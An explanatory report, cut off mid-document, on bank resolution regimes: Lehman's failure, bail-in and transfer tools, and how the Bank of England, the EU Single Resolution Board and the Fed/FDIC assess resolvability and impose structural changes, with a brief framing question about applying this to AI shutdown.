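# Resolvability assessments and structural changes ordered before failure: bank practice and its use for AI shutdown

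## What it means for a large bank to fail in an orderly way

When an ordinary company can no longer pay its debts, an insolvency official takes charge, stops payments to creditors, sells what the company owns and divides the proceeds. This may take years, which is bearable for most companies because their customers can buy elsewhere in the meantime. Customers of a large bank can't wait that long, because the money they live on is in current accounts, which are debts the bank owes them. If the bank stops paying its debts, wages and rents stop too. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments saw no way to let large banks fail without that damage, so they bailed many of them out with public money.

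Many countries have since built a separate procedure called resolution, in which a public authority handles a failing bank so that essential services continue and investors bear the losses. Resolvability is the degree to which a bank could go through resolution, or ordinary insolvency, in an orderly way. Ruth Smith, the Bank of England's executive director for resolution, writes in *Planning to fail* (2026) that Britain had no resolution regime before the crisis. Parliament passed a temporary act in 2008 and a lasting one, the Banking Act, in 2009. Banks can still fail under these rules, but the authorities try to preserve the services that other people depend on.

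### What went wrong at Lehman Brothers

The standard example of a disorderly failure is Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank whose parent company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, count 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, which are agreements whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. The parent had guaranteed thousands of its subsidiaries' derivatives contracts. Financial Regulation International's *Swap termination and the subordination of termination payments in the Lehman bankruptcy* explains that the parent's bankruptcy was therefore a default under those contracts, which allowed most of Lehman's trading partners to end them. More than 80 percent of the derivatives positions ended at the filing or soon after, according to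 the Hedge Fund Law Report; two weeks before the filing, Lehman had valued its positions at a net $22.2 billion in its own favour. A company in US bankruptcy also needs a judge's permission to keep running its accounts and cash systems as before. Lehman had hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before filing, and it asked for few such permissions at the start. Its managers had avoided planning for bankruptcy partly because they thought planning would bring it on. The group's US brokerage needed financing from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to last the week until Barclays took it over. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that the abruptness of the filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value, though they also record a view that the derivatives losses were much smaller, because trading partners had at first overstated their claims.

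### The tools of resolution

The international response came through the Financial Stability Board (FSB), where finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate their rules. In October 2011 the FSB adopted a twelve-point standard, which G20 leaders endorsed the next month. The FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014) keeps the text of the twelve points unchanged and adds guidance on applying them.

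The standard depends on the concept of a critical function, which is a service, such as payments or deposit accounts, whose sudden end would harm the economy or financial stability. Authorities keep these services running. The Single Resolution Board, the European Union's authority for the failure of large euro-area banks, notes that any part of the bank with no viable future still goes into ordinary insolvency.

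Timing matters more than it does for other companies. The point of non-viability is the moment at which a bank can no longer carry on, or soon will be unable to, and has no reasonable prospect of recovering. The FSB wants resolution to begin then, before the bank's debts exceed its assets and while shareholders still have something to lose. (In UK law the phrase also has a narrower use. At that point the Bank of England must make shareholders and the holders of the lowest-ranking debt take losses, even in some cases where it uses no other resolution power.)

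The authority then has two main ways to keep the bank open. One is a bail-in, in which it writes down the bank's debt or converts it into shares to restore the bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The bank stays in one piece and its former lenders end up owning it. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* (2026) sets out the order of losses: shareholders first, then holders of two kinds of bond that count as capital (Additional Tier 1 and Tier 2), then other subordinated lenders, then senior bondholders. UK law exempts insured deposits. Under a safeguard called "no creditor worse off", anyone who loses more than they would have lost in an insolvency can claim the difference.

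The alternative to a bail-in is a transfer, in which the authority sells all or part of the bank to a healthy buyer. If no suitable buyer comes forward over the weekend, the authority moves the bank into a bridge bank, a temporary company that it owns until it finds a buyer. The Bank of England used transfers to sell Dunfermline Building Society in 2009 and the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. It has never carried out a bail-in, the method intended for the largest banks, although it has had the power since 2013, and it concedes that examples are rare worldwide.

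The method a British bank should expect depends largely on its size. Under the thresholds Smith gives, in force since January 2026, a bank with more than £40 billion of assets gets a bail-in strategy, and one with between £25 billion and £40 billion gets either bail-in or transfer. The Bank of England may let a smaller bank go into a modified insolvency, in which the deposit insurer pays each customer up to £120,000. Customers who make regular payments from an account may be unable to wait for even a quick payout.

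A large bank is a group of companies, so the authority must also decide which of them enter resolution. Under a single point of entry, only the top holding company does, and its subsidiaries keep operating. This works only if losses can be passed up to the holding company, so each important subsidiary owes debt to its parent. When a subsidiary loses money, the authority cancels or converts that debt, which moves the loss to the parent. It then imposes the loss on the outside investors who hold the parent's shares and bonds. Under multiple points of entry, several companies in the group enter resolution separately, often in different countries. That suits a group whose national subsidiaries raise their own money and could survive apart. Lehman fit neither model. Its parent entered bankruptcy alone, much as in a single point of entry, but the guarantees spread the failure directly to the subsidiaries.

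### Plans, and who writes them

Banks and authorities prepare two kinds of plan. In a recovery plan, the bank lists what it could do to save itself under severe stress, such as raising capital or selling a business, and how quickly it could do so. A resolution plan, or living will, assumes these measures have failed. It identifies the bank's critical functions, how to preserve them or wind them down, the data the authority will need, and the obstacles to resolution.

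A plan of this kind can fail if the bank's own structure or practices get in the way. The FSB therefore asks authorities to assess resolvability regularly, at least for banks and other firms whose failure could shake the global system. Authorities should examine whether payments and other critical services could continue, how much the companies in the group owe each other, whether the firm can supply accurate information in time, and whether foreign authorities will cooperate. If they find an impediment, meaning a feature of the firm that would prevent or obstruct its resolution, the FSB says they should have the power to require changes to the firm's business practices, structure or organisation. They should also consider whether critical functions belong in separate companies shielded from the rest of the group. A duty to make such changes is a structural requirement, as distinct from a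 duty to write a plan. Because a firm that is still healthy bears the cost of these changes whether or not it ever fails, the FSB tells authorities to weigh the effect on its continuing business.

In Britain, the Bank of England must prepare a resolution plan for every institution in the regime and assess, normally each year, whether the plan is feasible and credible (Bank of England, 2024). In doing so, it must not count on a public bailout or on its own emergency loans. The largest firms, those with at least £100 billion of retail deposits, must also assess their own preparations and publish a summary, and the Bank of England then publishes its own view of each firm's preparations. In the EU, similarly, banks draft recovery plans and resolution authorities draft resolution plans, according to EU Monitor. For the euro area's largest banks, the resolution authority is the Single Resolution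 Board, working with national bodies.

When a deposit-taking bank fails in the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, generally takes it over. The holding company above it generally goes to the bankruptcy court like any other company, as the Congressional Research Service's *Lehman Brothers and IndyMac* explains. Large holding companies, rather than the authorities, therefore write the living wills, which show how the companies could go through bankruptcy without wider damage. They submit these plans to the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which judge them on a different scale from those used in Europe. In 2010 Congress also gave the FDIC a fallback, the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which lets it take over a large financial company outside the bankruptcy court.

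### One weekend at an imaginary bank

Suppose that a British bank called Calder has £200 billion of assets. A holding company owns the retail bank, a trading business in New York and a company that runs the group's computers. Calder has made bad property loans, its recovery plan has produced no buyer and no new capital, and large depositors are leaving. The Bank of England generally aims for three months of preparation, but it may not get them. The working assumption in *Responding to crises* (Smith, 2026) is that the Bank would have to carry out a resolution over a weekend.

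Much of the work is done before Friday evening. An independent valuer has reviewed the loan book. Officials have listed every share and bond Calder has issued, with its identification number, its governing law and the exchange where it trades. They have chosen an administrator to oversee the bank, spoken in confidence to the clearing systems that hold the securities, and warned foreign authorities. They have also drafted, from a published template, the legal instrument that will put Calder into resolution.

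After the markets close, the Bank of England and the supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, conclude that Calder is failing and that the other legal conditions hold. The valuer provisionally estimates the losses at £9 billion, which would leave shareholders with £1 billion. Officials judge that Calder needs £12 billion of capital to keep its licence and its customers' confidence. The other £11 billion has to come from Calder's investors.

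| £ billion | Before the losses | After the losses | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 200 | 191 | 191 |
| Deposits and other debts left untouched | 173 | 173 | 173 |
| Senior bonds | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Tier 2 bonds | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Additional Tier 1 bonds | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capital from shareholders | 10 | 1 | 12 |

Cancelling the two lowest classes of bond provides £5 billion, and the other £6 billion comes from the senior bondholders. The bank's capital rises because it owes less, although no new money enters the bank.

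On Sunday evening the Bank of England signs and publishes the instrument. Calder's shares pass to a depositary, and the old shareholders receive nothing for them. Trading in the affected bonds stops. Bondholders who have taken losses receive a provisional right to shares. The number of shares depends on a fuller valuation, and the lowest-ranking classes may get none. In the meantime the administrator votes the shares, and the Bank of England may remove directors. On Monday the branches open and the cards work. Calder has a month to produce a plan that deals with the causes of its failure. The Bank of England expects to hand the shares to their new owners within about six months, or later if the case is complicated.

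Almost all of this has to be arranged in advance. The holding company must already have issued the £17 billion of bonds, because nobody will buy a bond from Calder on Friday night. The New York subsidiary must already owe its parent enough internal debt to pass its losses up. Under UK law, courts must disregard the resolution when they decide whether Calder has defaulted, but for bonds and contracts under foreign law the Bank must rely on wording that Calder agreed years earlier or on help from foreign authorities. The computer company needs contracts that oblige it to keep serving the retail bank, including under a new owner. Calder's systems must be able to produce the essential figures for each company in the group quickly, and the FSB gives 24 hours as an example. There must also be a source of cash, because depositors may keep withdrawing money on Monday even though the bank is solvent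 again.

A similar problem could arise with AI if a developer or government had to shut down a model, deployment, group of agents or training run that other services depended on. Could structural requirements imposed while the system was still working normally make such a shutdown feasible?

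## How the Bank of England and the EU's Single Resolution Board assess banks

Calder's weekend went well because the bonds, the contracts and the data were in place before Friday. For a real bank, the resolution authority has to judge in advance whether these are in place. The Bank of England uses a legal test and a more practical assessment that ends in published grades. The Single Resolution Board uses similar grades but bases them on a detailed questionnaire, and it has begun to rely much more on tests.

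### The legal test in Britain

Under *The Bank Recovery and Resolution (No. 2) Order 2014* (2014), a bank is resolvable if the Bank of England concludes that it would be "feasible and credible" to put it through resolution or insolvency. The process must also avoid, as far as possible, serious harm to the UK financial system and interruption of the bank's critical functions. A strategy is feasible if the authority could carry it out in the time available, and credible if the consequences for everyone else would be acceptable. For example, officials could easily switch off a large bank's payment services, but the strategy would not be credible because of the harm to customers.

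The Bank of England has to consider how a bank might fail both on its own and during a wider financial crisis. In either case, it cannot assume a bailout, emergency loans or any other Bank of England lending with unusual collateral, duration or interest rates. Without this rule, almost any bank would look resolvable. The rule applies only to the assessment, so in a real failure the Bank of England could still lend through a special facility against a wider range of collateral than it usually accepts, according to its *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2022).

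The assessment has four consecutive stages, taken from *Resolution Plans*, a chapter of an EU regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Calder is again the example.

Officials begin by asking whether ordinary insolvency would be credible, given how liquidation would affect market confidence, payment systems, other banks' borrowing costs and the supply of financial services to the economy. Liquidating Calder is not credible because its customers would lose the use of their accounts, so officials need not ask whether it is feasible. Liquidating a small bank might be credible, and officials would then check whether the bank's systems could give the deposit insurer, in time, the amount of each customer's money that the insurance covers.

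Officials next choose a bail-in with a single point of entry as the preferred strategy, because Calder manages its cash, risks and computers centrally and its holding company issued the bonds that will bear losses. They may add a variant strategy for cases where the preferred one would not work.

In the third stage, officials assess whether that strategy is feasible. They look for impediments under at least five headings: structure and operations, financial resources, information, cross-border issues and legal issues. At Calder, they would check how far the retail bank depends on the group's computer company, whether foreign law might shield some bonds from the bail-in, and whether suppliers could cancel their contracts when resolution began.

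Officials assess credibility last. They again consider the effects on markets, payment systems, other firms and the wider economy, this time from a bail-in instead of a liquidation. A bail-in that would go to plan at Calder could still fail at this stage if it were likely to frighten investors away from the bonds of every other British bank. *Article 32 Assessment of credibility of a resolution strategy*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another UK regulator, gives the British wording, under which only effects on the United Kingdom count. If a strategy fails, officials can revise it or try another, and then assess that. The EU has its own version of the regulation, and a document from the Council of the EU (2026) describes a draft that would reorganise the assessment there.

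### Three outcomes and five grades

For the largest banks, the Bank of England feeds the legal test with findings from its Resolvability Assessment Framework. The Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024) sets out three outcomes that a bank has to achieve:

- Adequate financial resources. The bank needs enough capital and debt to absorb losses, and it must be able to value its assets quickly and to forecast and find the cash it will need.
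- Continuity and restructuring. Financial contracts, suppliers and access to payment systems must survive the resolution, and the bank must be able to plan the changes that will make it viable again.
- Co-ordination and communication. Managers must be able to take decisions, keep key posts filled and deal with staff, authorities, customers and markets.

Policies on eight "barriers", such as valuations and restructuring planning, support these outcomes. The Bank of England examines a firm on each barrier, then grades it on each outcome.

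The best grade is "no material issues currently identified". An "area for further enhancement" means the firm needs to do more work to reduce the risks of carrying out a resolution. In the Bank of England's terms, a "shortcoming" may impede the preferred resolution strategy, and a "deficiency" is likely to impede it. "Substantive impediment" refers to a statutory procedure through which the Bank can direct a firm to remove the problem. A minor issue that a firm neglects may become a shortcoming by the next assessment. The Bank gives no overall pass or fail because it regards resolvability as a spectrum.

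### What the Bank of England found in 2022 and 2024

The first two assessments covered the same eight banks. The Bank of England warns against comparing the banks directly because they differ in size, business and resolution strategy, so the table is more useful for following one bank from 2022 to 2024 than for ranking them.

| Bank | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Enhancement: valuations, restructuring | Enhancement: valuations, restructuring, service contracts |
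| HSBC | Shortcomings: cash forecasts, restructuring, records of market infrastructure. Enhancement: valuations, governance | Enhancement: cash forecasts, valuations |
| Lloyds | Shortcoming: cash forecasts | Enhancement: valuations |
| Nationwide | Enhancement: cash forecasts | No material issues |
| NatWest | Enhancement: cash forecasts, records of services and contracts | No material issues |
| Santander UK | No material issues | No material issues |
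| Standard Chartered | Shortcomings: cash forecasts, valuations, restructuring. Enhancement: governance | Shortcoming: restructuring. Enhancement: valuations |
| Virgin Money UK | Enhancement: cash forecasts, valuations, restructuring, governance and communication | Enhancement: restructuring |

In 2022 the Bank of England found seven shortcomings across three banks: HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. All three had a shortcoming in how they analysed their need for cash in a resolution. At HSBC and Standard Chartered the problem extended to collateral, the assets a bank can pledge in return for a loan. They could not adequately identify what collateral would be available and project how it would change. Directors and officials would need those figures to decide how much the bank had to borrow. Lloyds reported that it had done further work on the problem before the Bank of England published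 its findings.

HSBC's restructuring shortcoming arose partly from its multiple-point-of-entry strategy, under which a resolution could require major changes to the group's structure. HSBC was not ready to carry out a wide enough range of changes in a reasonable time. It also had no central record of its links to the less important payment, clearing and settlement systems, which could cause delays and legal risk. Standard Chartered's valuation models did not adapt well to different assumptions, and the bank had trouble analysing several scenarios at once, so an independent valuer might have struggled to estimate the losses. Standard Chartered had also failed to identify and evaluate all its restructuring options.

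By 2024 the Bank of England had lifted six of the seven shortcomings. The seventh, on restructuring at Standard Chartered, remained in a different form. Standard Chartered had made significant progress in identifying its options but was still weak at planning how to carry them out. Neither assessment found a deficiency or a substantive impediment at any bank.

In its first assessment, in 2022, the Bank of England reviewed documents and did not directly test what banks could do. For the second, it set all eight banks five exercises on financial resources. In two of these, officials examined how banks obtained legal advice on whether the debt that a bail-in would use was eligible, and how they checked the data they reported about that debt. In another, the banks had to value their assets and liabilities as they would for a resolution. They also had three business days to hand over the documents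 an independent valuer would need to start work.

The cash exercise ran on two dates in late 2023. Each time, a bank had 24 hours to forecast 180 days of a crisis. Resolution began on day 90 in the first forecast and on day 65 in the second. The change of day mattered because officials had found in 2022 that banks needed to get better at moving the date of failure in their forecasts without losing detail.

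The closer inspection found problems that the first assessment had missed or had not looked for. Lloyds had no valuation issue in 2022, but in 2024 the Bank of England found that its valuations needed more detail and that it had to prepare more of the information for a valuer. Few of the eight banks had tested what would happen to their valuations if several assumptions changed together, as they would in most crises. In a separate exercise in 2022–23, some banks were slow to provide information on the assets they could pledge for cash, including legal terms that might prevent them from transferring a loan to a lender. Boards at a minority of banks showed limited engagement, and in isolated cases were unfamiliar with key concepts of resolution.

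The Bank of England also stated its conclusion a little more cautiously after the bank failures of 2023. In 2022 it announced that the banks' preparations overcame the "too big to fail" problem, and in 2024 it wrote that they continued to address the problem.

### The 2026–27 assessment

The third assessment concentrates on continuity and restructuring, which the Bank of England had previously judged mostly from documents. The eight banks' successors in the programme had to submit their own reports by 2 October 2026, and the Bank of England plans to publish its findings in June 2027. *Preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment* (Smith, 2026), a letter to banks' finance chiefs, sets out the timetable and the tests.

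| What the bank has to produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Details of its financial contracts | 48 hours |
| Data on every liability that a bail-in might affect | 48 hours |
| A ranked list of restructuring options | 2 weeks |
| A detailed plan for carrying out the options that the Bank of England selects | 4 weeks |
| An agreement for services to continue during the restructuring | 1 week |
| Documents supporting a sample of that agreement | 1 week |
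| A first estimate of the range of write-downs | 4 weeks |
| An updated estimate that reflects the selected options | 4 weeks |

The bank times its own trial run for the contract data and reports the results. The Bank of England sets most of the other exercises, and several depend on one another. For example, a bank might propose selling its overseas card business. If officials select that option, the bank has to plan the sale, draft an agreement letting the card business keep using the group's computers, and work out how the sale would change bondholders' losses. Because these exercises are linked, officials are more likely to notice an inconsistency between two departments' figures than if they reviewed each document separately. Officials will also meet each bank to go through its bail-in manual and discuss how it would keep its access to payment systems or find a backup.

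The exercises share a single failure scenario. Each bank may write its own, provided that the economic stress is at least as severe as in the Bank of England's 2025 stress test. In the scenario, the bank's reputation suffers from the start and its share price falls sharply. It tries short-term recovery measures, which bring in little or nothing. It must also suffer at least one severe outflow of cash, worse or longer than in its main internal stress test. The bank reaches the point of non-viability at the peak of the stress, but its core capital must not fall to zero. Banks should also consider what they would do if key staff were missing or computer systems failed.

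These conditions make it harder for a bank to invent a crisis it could easily handle. But the banks submitted their scenarios for review in March, and they have known since February what most of the exercises would be. The four weeks allowed for planning a restructuring are close to the month that a real bank would have after resolution began, but a bank would have four weeks to estimate the write-downs only if it declined slowly. If depositors withdrew their money within days, officials would have to rely on the data from the 48-hour exercises and whatever estimates already existed.

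The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Amendments to Resolution Assessment threshold and Recovery Plans review frequency* (2026) raised the threshold for these reporting and public disclosure duties from £50 billion to £100 billion of retail deposits on 1 April 2026. According to the Bank of England's consultation paper, the higher threshold would, other things being equal, keep the existing group of banks in scope. Its main effect is to keep growing medium-sized banks out. Those banks must still prepare for resolution if their strategy is bail-in or transfer, and officials still assess them, but neither the bank nor the Bank of England publishes the result. Assessments of the largest banks will also become less frequent, and Smith expects the fourth no earlier than 2029–30.

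### The EU's heatmap

The Single Resolution Board groups its expectations of banks into seven dimensions:

1. Governance
2. Capacity to absorb losses and restore capital
3. Liquidity and funding in resolution
4. Operational continuity and access to payment, clearing and settlement systems
5. Information systems and data
6. Communication
7. Separability, transferability and restructuring

Separability is the ability to detach one part of a bank without stopping the rest. Transferability is the ability to hand that part to a buyer.

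Each dimension contains several principles, and each principle contains capabilities, which are things a bank must be able to do. The Single Resolution Board's officials assess these capabilities with a questionnaire that the Board calls a heatmap, described in its *Resolvability of Banking Union banks* (2026). The team responsible for a bank first rates each capability's importance to that bank's resolution strategy as low, medium, high or not applicable. It then rates how far the bank has put the capability in place, usually as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The combined ratings lead to one of five outcomes for the principle.

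| Single Resolution Board outcome | Effect on the resolution strategy | Nearest Bank of England term |
|---|---|---|
| No material issues currently identified (green) | The Board can carry it out; regular tests should confirm this | No material issues currently identified |
| Area to be further enhanced (yellow) | Does not impede it, but the bank should improve | Area for further enhancement |
| Shortcoming (light orange) | May impede it | Shortcoming |
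| Severe shortcoming (dark orange) | Likely to impede it | Deficiency |
| Impediment (red) | Impedes one of its elements | Substantive impediment |

The terms in the last pair match only loosely, because the Bank of England's term refers to a legal procedure and the Board's is a grade that may lead to one.

Marven, an imaginary euro-area bank, has bail-in as its strategy. One capability under the principle on collateral might be to list the assets Marven could pledge for cash and state how long each type would take to use. The team rates the impact as high because a bail-in would restore Marven's capital without bringing in money, and many of its assets are business loans that the central bank does not normally accept as collateral. If the plan had been to sell Marven to a larger bank with plenty of cash, the team might have rated the impact as medium.

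Marven rates itself compliant and sends in its manual. In a trial run, it lists its bonds within a day but takes eight days to list its business loans, because staff have to read the contracts to find out which ones allow a transfer. The team rates the capability materially non-compliant.

It then considers this result together with the other capabilities under the same principle. The Board's report gives no formula for this step, so the outcome here is only illustrative. An eight-day delay might leave Marven short of cash in its first week after the bail-in. The outcome is a shortcoming if the team thinks this may impede the strategy, and a severe shortcoming if it thinks this is likely to. For a shortcoming, Marven could expect to provide updates more often and repeat the test. A severe shortcoming could bring tighter deadlines and possibly the formal procedure for removing substantive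 impediments.

The report published in July 2026 covers banks' resolvability at the end of 2025. It includes 78 banking groups under the Board's direct authority and 32 smaller ones that national authorities oversee. For the larger groups, the Board used its older method to compare 2025 with 2023 and found progress in all seven dimensions. Liquidity, information systems and separability had been the weakest areas in 2023 and improved the most, though information systems and separability still need work. The smaller groups progressed most in supplying information, but some still had gaps in measuring their liquidity, passing losses up to the parent and assessing risks to their operations.

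The first results from the new heatmap are provisional. On principles where the Board has not recently changed its guidance, most banks fell into the two best outcomes. The charts show no grade below "severe shortcoming", so it seems that no bank received the worst outcome. Unlike the Bank of England, the Board reports on banks collectively, so outsiders cannot follow one bank's problems from year to year as they can with Standard Chartered. Each bank learns its own grades at a workshop and in a summary of its resolution plan.

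The Board has also raised its standards and now expects banks to keep a permanent, regularly updated store of valuation data, because recent crises showed that they could not always collect this data quickly on request. Banks have until 2030 to meet the new expectations on valuation and until 2027 to show that they could carry out a transfer. The Board will generally not take intrusive action over these capabilities before those deadlines. A bank that failed in 2028 could therefore have a valuation weakness that the Board knew about but had not yet required it to fix.

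From the 2026 planning cycle onwards, tests are to become the main evidence. Each bank has a test programme for 2026 to 2028, and together the programmes contain more than 200 tests in 2026 and more than 260 in each of the next two years. Most of the 2026 tests are trial runs, and the common priorities are bail-in and the information systems that support operational continuity. In a 2025 liquidity exercise, for example, banks had to submit a standard set of cash data for the group, its main subsidiaries and its important currencies on five consecutive business days.

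### Evidence that the banks supply

Both authorities depend heavily on what banks tell them. The Single Resolution Board has compared banks' ratings of themselves with its own teams' ratings and found reasonable agreement. This is only weak evidence that the ratings are right, because both sides use the same list of capabilities and the team starts from the bank's self-assessment. If a bank overlooks a problem and the team has no test result to check the bank's account against, both ratings will contain the same error.

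When the bank and the team disagree on principles with settled guidance, the bank usually considers itself compliant and the team considers it largely compliant. The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if banks rated themselves somewhat generously. The largest gaps concern valuation, separability and transferability, and communication. The Board links these to its new guidance, which is plausible, since a bank may not yet have absorbed what the Board expects. But banks also have little everyday practice in valuing themselves for a resolution or separating a business quickly, so their managers may have little experience to judge by.

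The British assessments offer a better check, because officials examined the banks more closely the second time. In some cases, the Bank of England's own exercises revealed more serious problems than a bank's internal auditors had found. Banks that ran realistic drills with their directors were generally better able to show that their preparations worked. But five exercises at eight banks produced no deficiency, which suggests that the 2022 self-reports had not hidden anything very serious in the areas tested. The more detailed tests of continuity and restructuring are still to come, so there is not yet the same reassurance about the clean grades NatWest and Santander UK had in those areas in 2024.

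More tests will not make the evidence fully independent, because in the EU the banks run the tests themselves. The Board encourages banks to appoint independent observers but does not require it, and most banks have indicated that they intend to appoint one. A trial run is still harder to embellish than a manual, because it shows whether the data arrive on time and pass the checks.

Even perfectly accurate grades would leave out some risks, because the Bank of England grades firms only on what they can control. It assumes that foreign authorities will cooperate, and the grades don't measure its own readiness. They also don't measure how much cash a firm holds. Officials assess only the firm's ability to forecast, monitor and find cash, so a bank could earn a clean grade for financial resources and still run out of money.

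## How the Federal Reserve and the FDIC judge living wills

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC assess a plan that the bank's holding company must write under section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The plan is for a bankruptcy that a judge would oversee, whereas the Bank of England and the Single Resolution Board assess banks for a procedure that the authorities would run themselves. The FDIC also collects plans from large insured banks under a separate rule. In June 2026, it proposed cutting back that rule.

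### Who files, and what the agencies decide

Section 165(d) applies to bank holding companies with at least $250 billion of assets and to some with between $100 billion and $250 billion. It also applies to foreign banks with at least $250 billion of assets and a US banking business, and to other financial companies that a council of US regulators has placed under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The agencies' joint regulation, titled *Resolution Plans* like the British rules, divides these companies into three groups.

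| Group | Plan due | Type of plan |
|---|---|---|
| The eight US banks most important to the global financial system and, as a rule, any non-bank company | Every two years | Full and targeted plans in turn |
| Other large banks with substantial US business | Every three years | Full and targeted plans in turn |
| The rest, mostly foreign banks with a smaller US business | Every three years | Reduced plan |

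In a full plan, the company sets out its whole strategy. A targeted plan covers the most important parts, such as the capital and cash that the strategy needs, and the questions that the agencies choose for that round. The company must allow for the possibility of failing in a severe recession, using economic conditions that the Federal Reserve supplies. It can't rely on extraordinary support from any government. A US company's board of directors must approve the plan.

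The agencies then decide whether the plan is "not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution" under the US Bankruptcy Code. An orderly resolution here means a reorganisation or liquidation that takes a reasonable time and substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to US financial stability. The regulation doesn't define "credible", which leaves the agencies a good deal of discretion. Although they are formally judging the plan, they also question the company's staff and test its systems, because a plan is of little use if the company can't carry it out.

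### Deficiencies and shortcomings

*§ 381.8 Review of resolution plans; resubmission of deficient resolution plans*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the US grades. A deficiency is a weakness that could undermine the feasibility of the plan, alone or together with other weaknesses. A shortcoming is a weakness that raises questions about feasibility but is not considered a deficiency by both agencies. If the FDIC sees a deficiency and the Federal Reserve sees only a shortcoming, the official finding is therefore a shortcoming.

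After a finding of deficiency, the company normally has 90 days to submit a revised plan. It must explain its revisions, list any changes it proposes to its structure or operations, with a timetable, and argue that the plan now works. If it misses the deadline or the revised plan does not fix the deficiencies, the agencies can jointly impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict the company's growth, activities or operations. eCFR's *§ 381.9 Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan* allows them to order the company to sell parts of its business if it has still not fixed the plan two years later and the sale is necessary for an orderly bankruptcy.

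A shortcoming is much less urgent. The company has until its next plan, usually two or three years later, to fix the weakness or explain it satisfactorily. If it does neither, the agencies may choose to call the weakness a deficiency.

The US terms do not match the British ones. A US deficiency "could undermine" a plan. That sounds closer to the Bank of England's shortcoming, which may impede the strategy, than to its deficiency, which is likely to. British banks have had no deficiencies while several US banks have, but because the terms differ, this is poor evidence that the British banks were better prepared.

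### The early plans and the rejections of 2016

In August 2014 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC told 11 large banks that they had found "specific shortcomings" in the banks' first plans and wanted new ones, as Huddleston (2014) reported in *Fed, FDIC tell banks their bankruptcy plans ‘are not credible’*.

In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC ruled on the plans that the eight largest US banks had submitted in July 2015. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) names five banks whose plans both agencies rejected under the statutory test: JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's, and neither rejected Citigroup's (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). Ryan, Alix and colleagues found in *Agencies'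 Resolution Plan Feedback* (2016) that all eight banks, including Citigroup, had deficiencies, shortcomings or both.

The agencies could disagree this way because each did its own review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the two processes as separate but similar in a report that month, also titled *Resolution Plans*.

The banks had until 1 October 2016 to explain how they had remedied any deficiencies, report their progress on shortcomings and write a section for the public. To make time for this, the agencies postponed the next regular plans by a year, to July 2017. They also published their letters to the banks for the first time, with few redactions, and explained how they had reached their decisions. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (2016), the agencies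 had previously treated the letters as confidential, so outsiders could not know exactly what a bank had got wrong.

By December 2016, four of the five banks had fixed their deficiencies, but Wells Fargo had not, and the agencies restricted its growth. The agencies found no deficiencies in any of the eight banks' 2017 plans, according to FindKnowDo's *No Deficiencies Found in Revised Resolution Plans of Eight Large Domestic Banks*. The law firm Moore & Van Allen notes that the agencies still found shortcomings in at least some of the eight banks' plans in every round before the 2025 plans.

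The grades improved quickly, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changes at the banks and how much from the banks learning to write the plans the agencies wanted. Tests are better evidence of change, and in the next major dispute the agencies argued about a test result.

### How Citigroup failed a test

When Lehman's parent company went bankrupt, its trading partners used the bankruptcy to end most of their derivatives contracts with Lehman at once. Under Citigroup's plan, the group would instead close, sell or transfer its derivatives and trading positions gradually after its parent's bankruptcy. The bank has to forecast how much capital and cash this would use, because its trading subsidiaries need enough of both to last until the process is finished.

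While reviewing the 2023 plan, the agencies gave Citigroup economic assumptions that differed from those in the plan and asked it to simulate the unwind twice. It had to complete the "fast run" in a short time, but in the "slow run" staff had longer to check the results through the bank's usual procedures. Federal Reserve (2024), the agencies' letter to Citigroup, reports that the bank's forecasting tools could not incorporate the new assumptions. Unreliable data and weak checks also contributed to materially inaccurate estimates of the capital and cash required.

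An error of this kind could make a resolution fail. Suppose a bank's plan allows $6 billion of cash for a London subsidiary to close its contracts. Interest rates then rise sharply, trading partners demand more collateral, and the subsidiary needs $9 billion. If the bank's model still gives $6 billion, the parent may send the subsidiary too little money before filing for bankruptcy. The subsidiary could then run out of cash halfway through closing its contracts and enter bankruptcy as well.

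The agencies agreed about what had gone wrong at Citigroup but disagreed about how serious it was. The FDIC considered the problem a deficiency because of its size and effect, and concluded that the whole plan failed the statutory test. The Federal Reserve considered it a shortcoming, so that became the official finding, and Citigroup did not have to submit a new plan within 90 days. The agencies also found weaknesses in the plans of Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, but none in the other four large banks' plans, BankersOnline reports.

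Even a shortcoming required a lot of work from Citigroup. By 1 September 2024 it had to give the agencies a list of the main repairs, with dates. With its 2025 plan it had to supply the results of its own tests and independent confirmation that the repairs were finished, the new controls worked and the estimates were reliable. The agencies also thought it should send regular progress reports to its directors and to them, pointing out any missed deadlines.

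Under the letter, Citigroup also had to show in its 2025 plan that it could model the unwind separately for each trading partner, which it had previously been unable to do. The bank had to explain how it would keep critical services going if it entered bankruptcy with far less capital and cash than it needed, and to identify the foreign approvals its strategy depended on.

Officials would probably not have found the derivatives problem by reading the plan, because its estimates used assumptions the bank had prepared for. The Bank of England changed the date of failure in its cash exercise for a similar reason.

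### The letters of 2026

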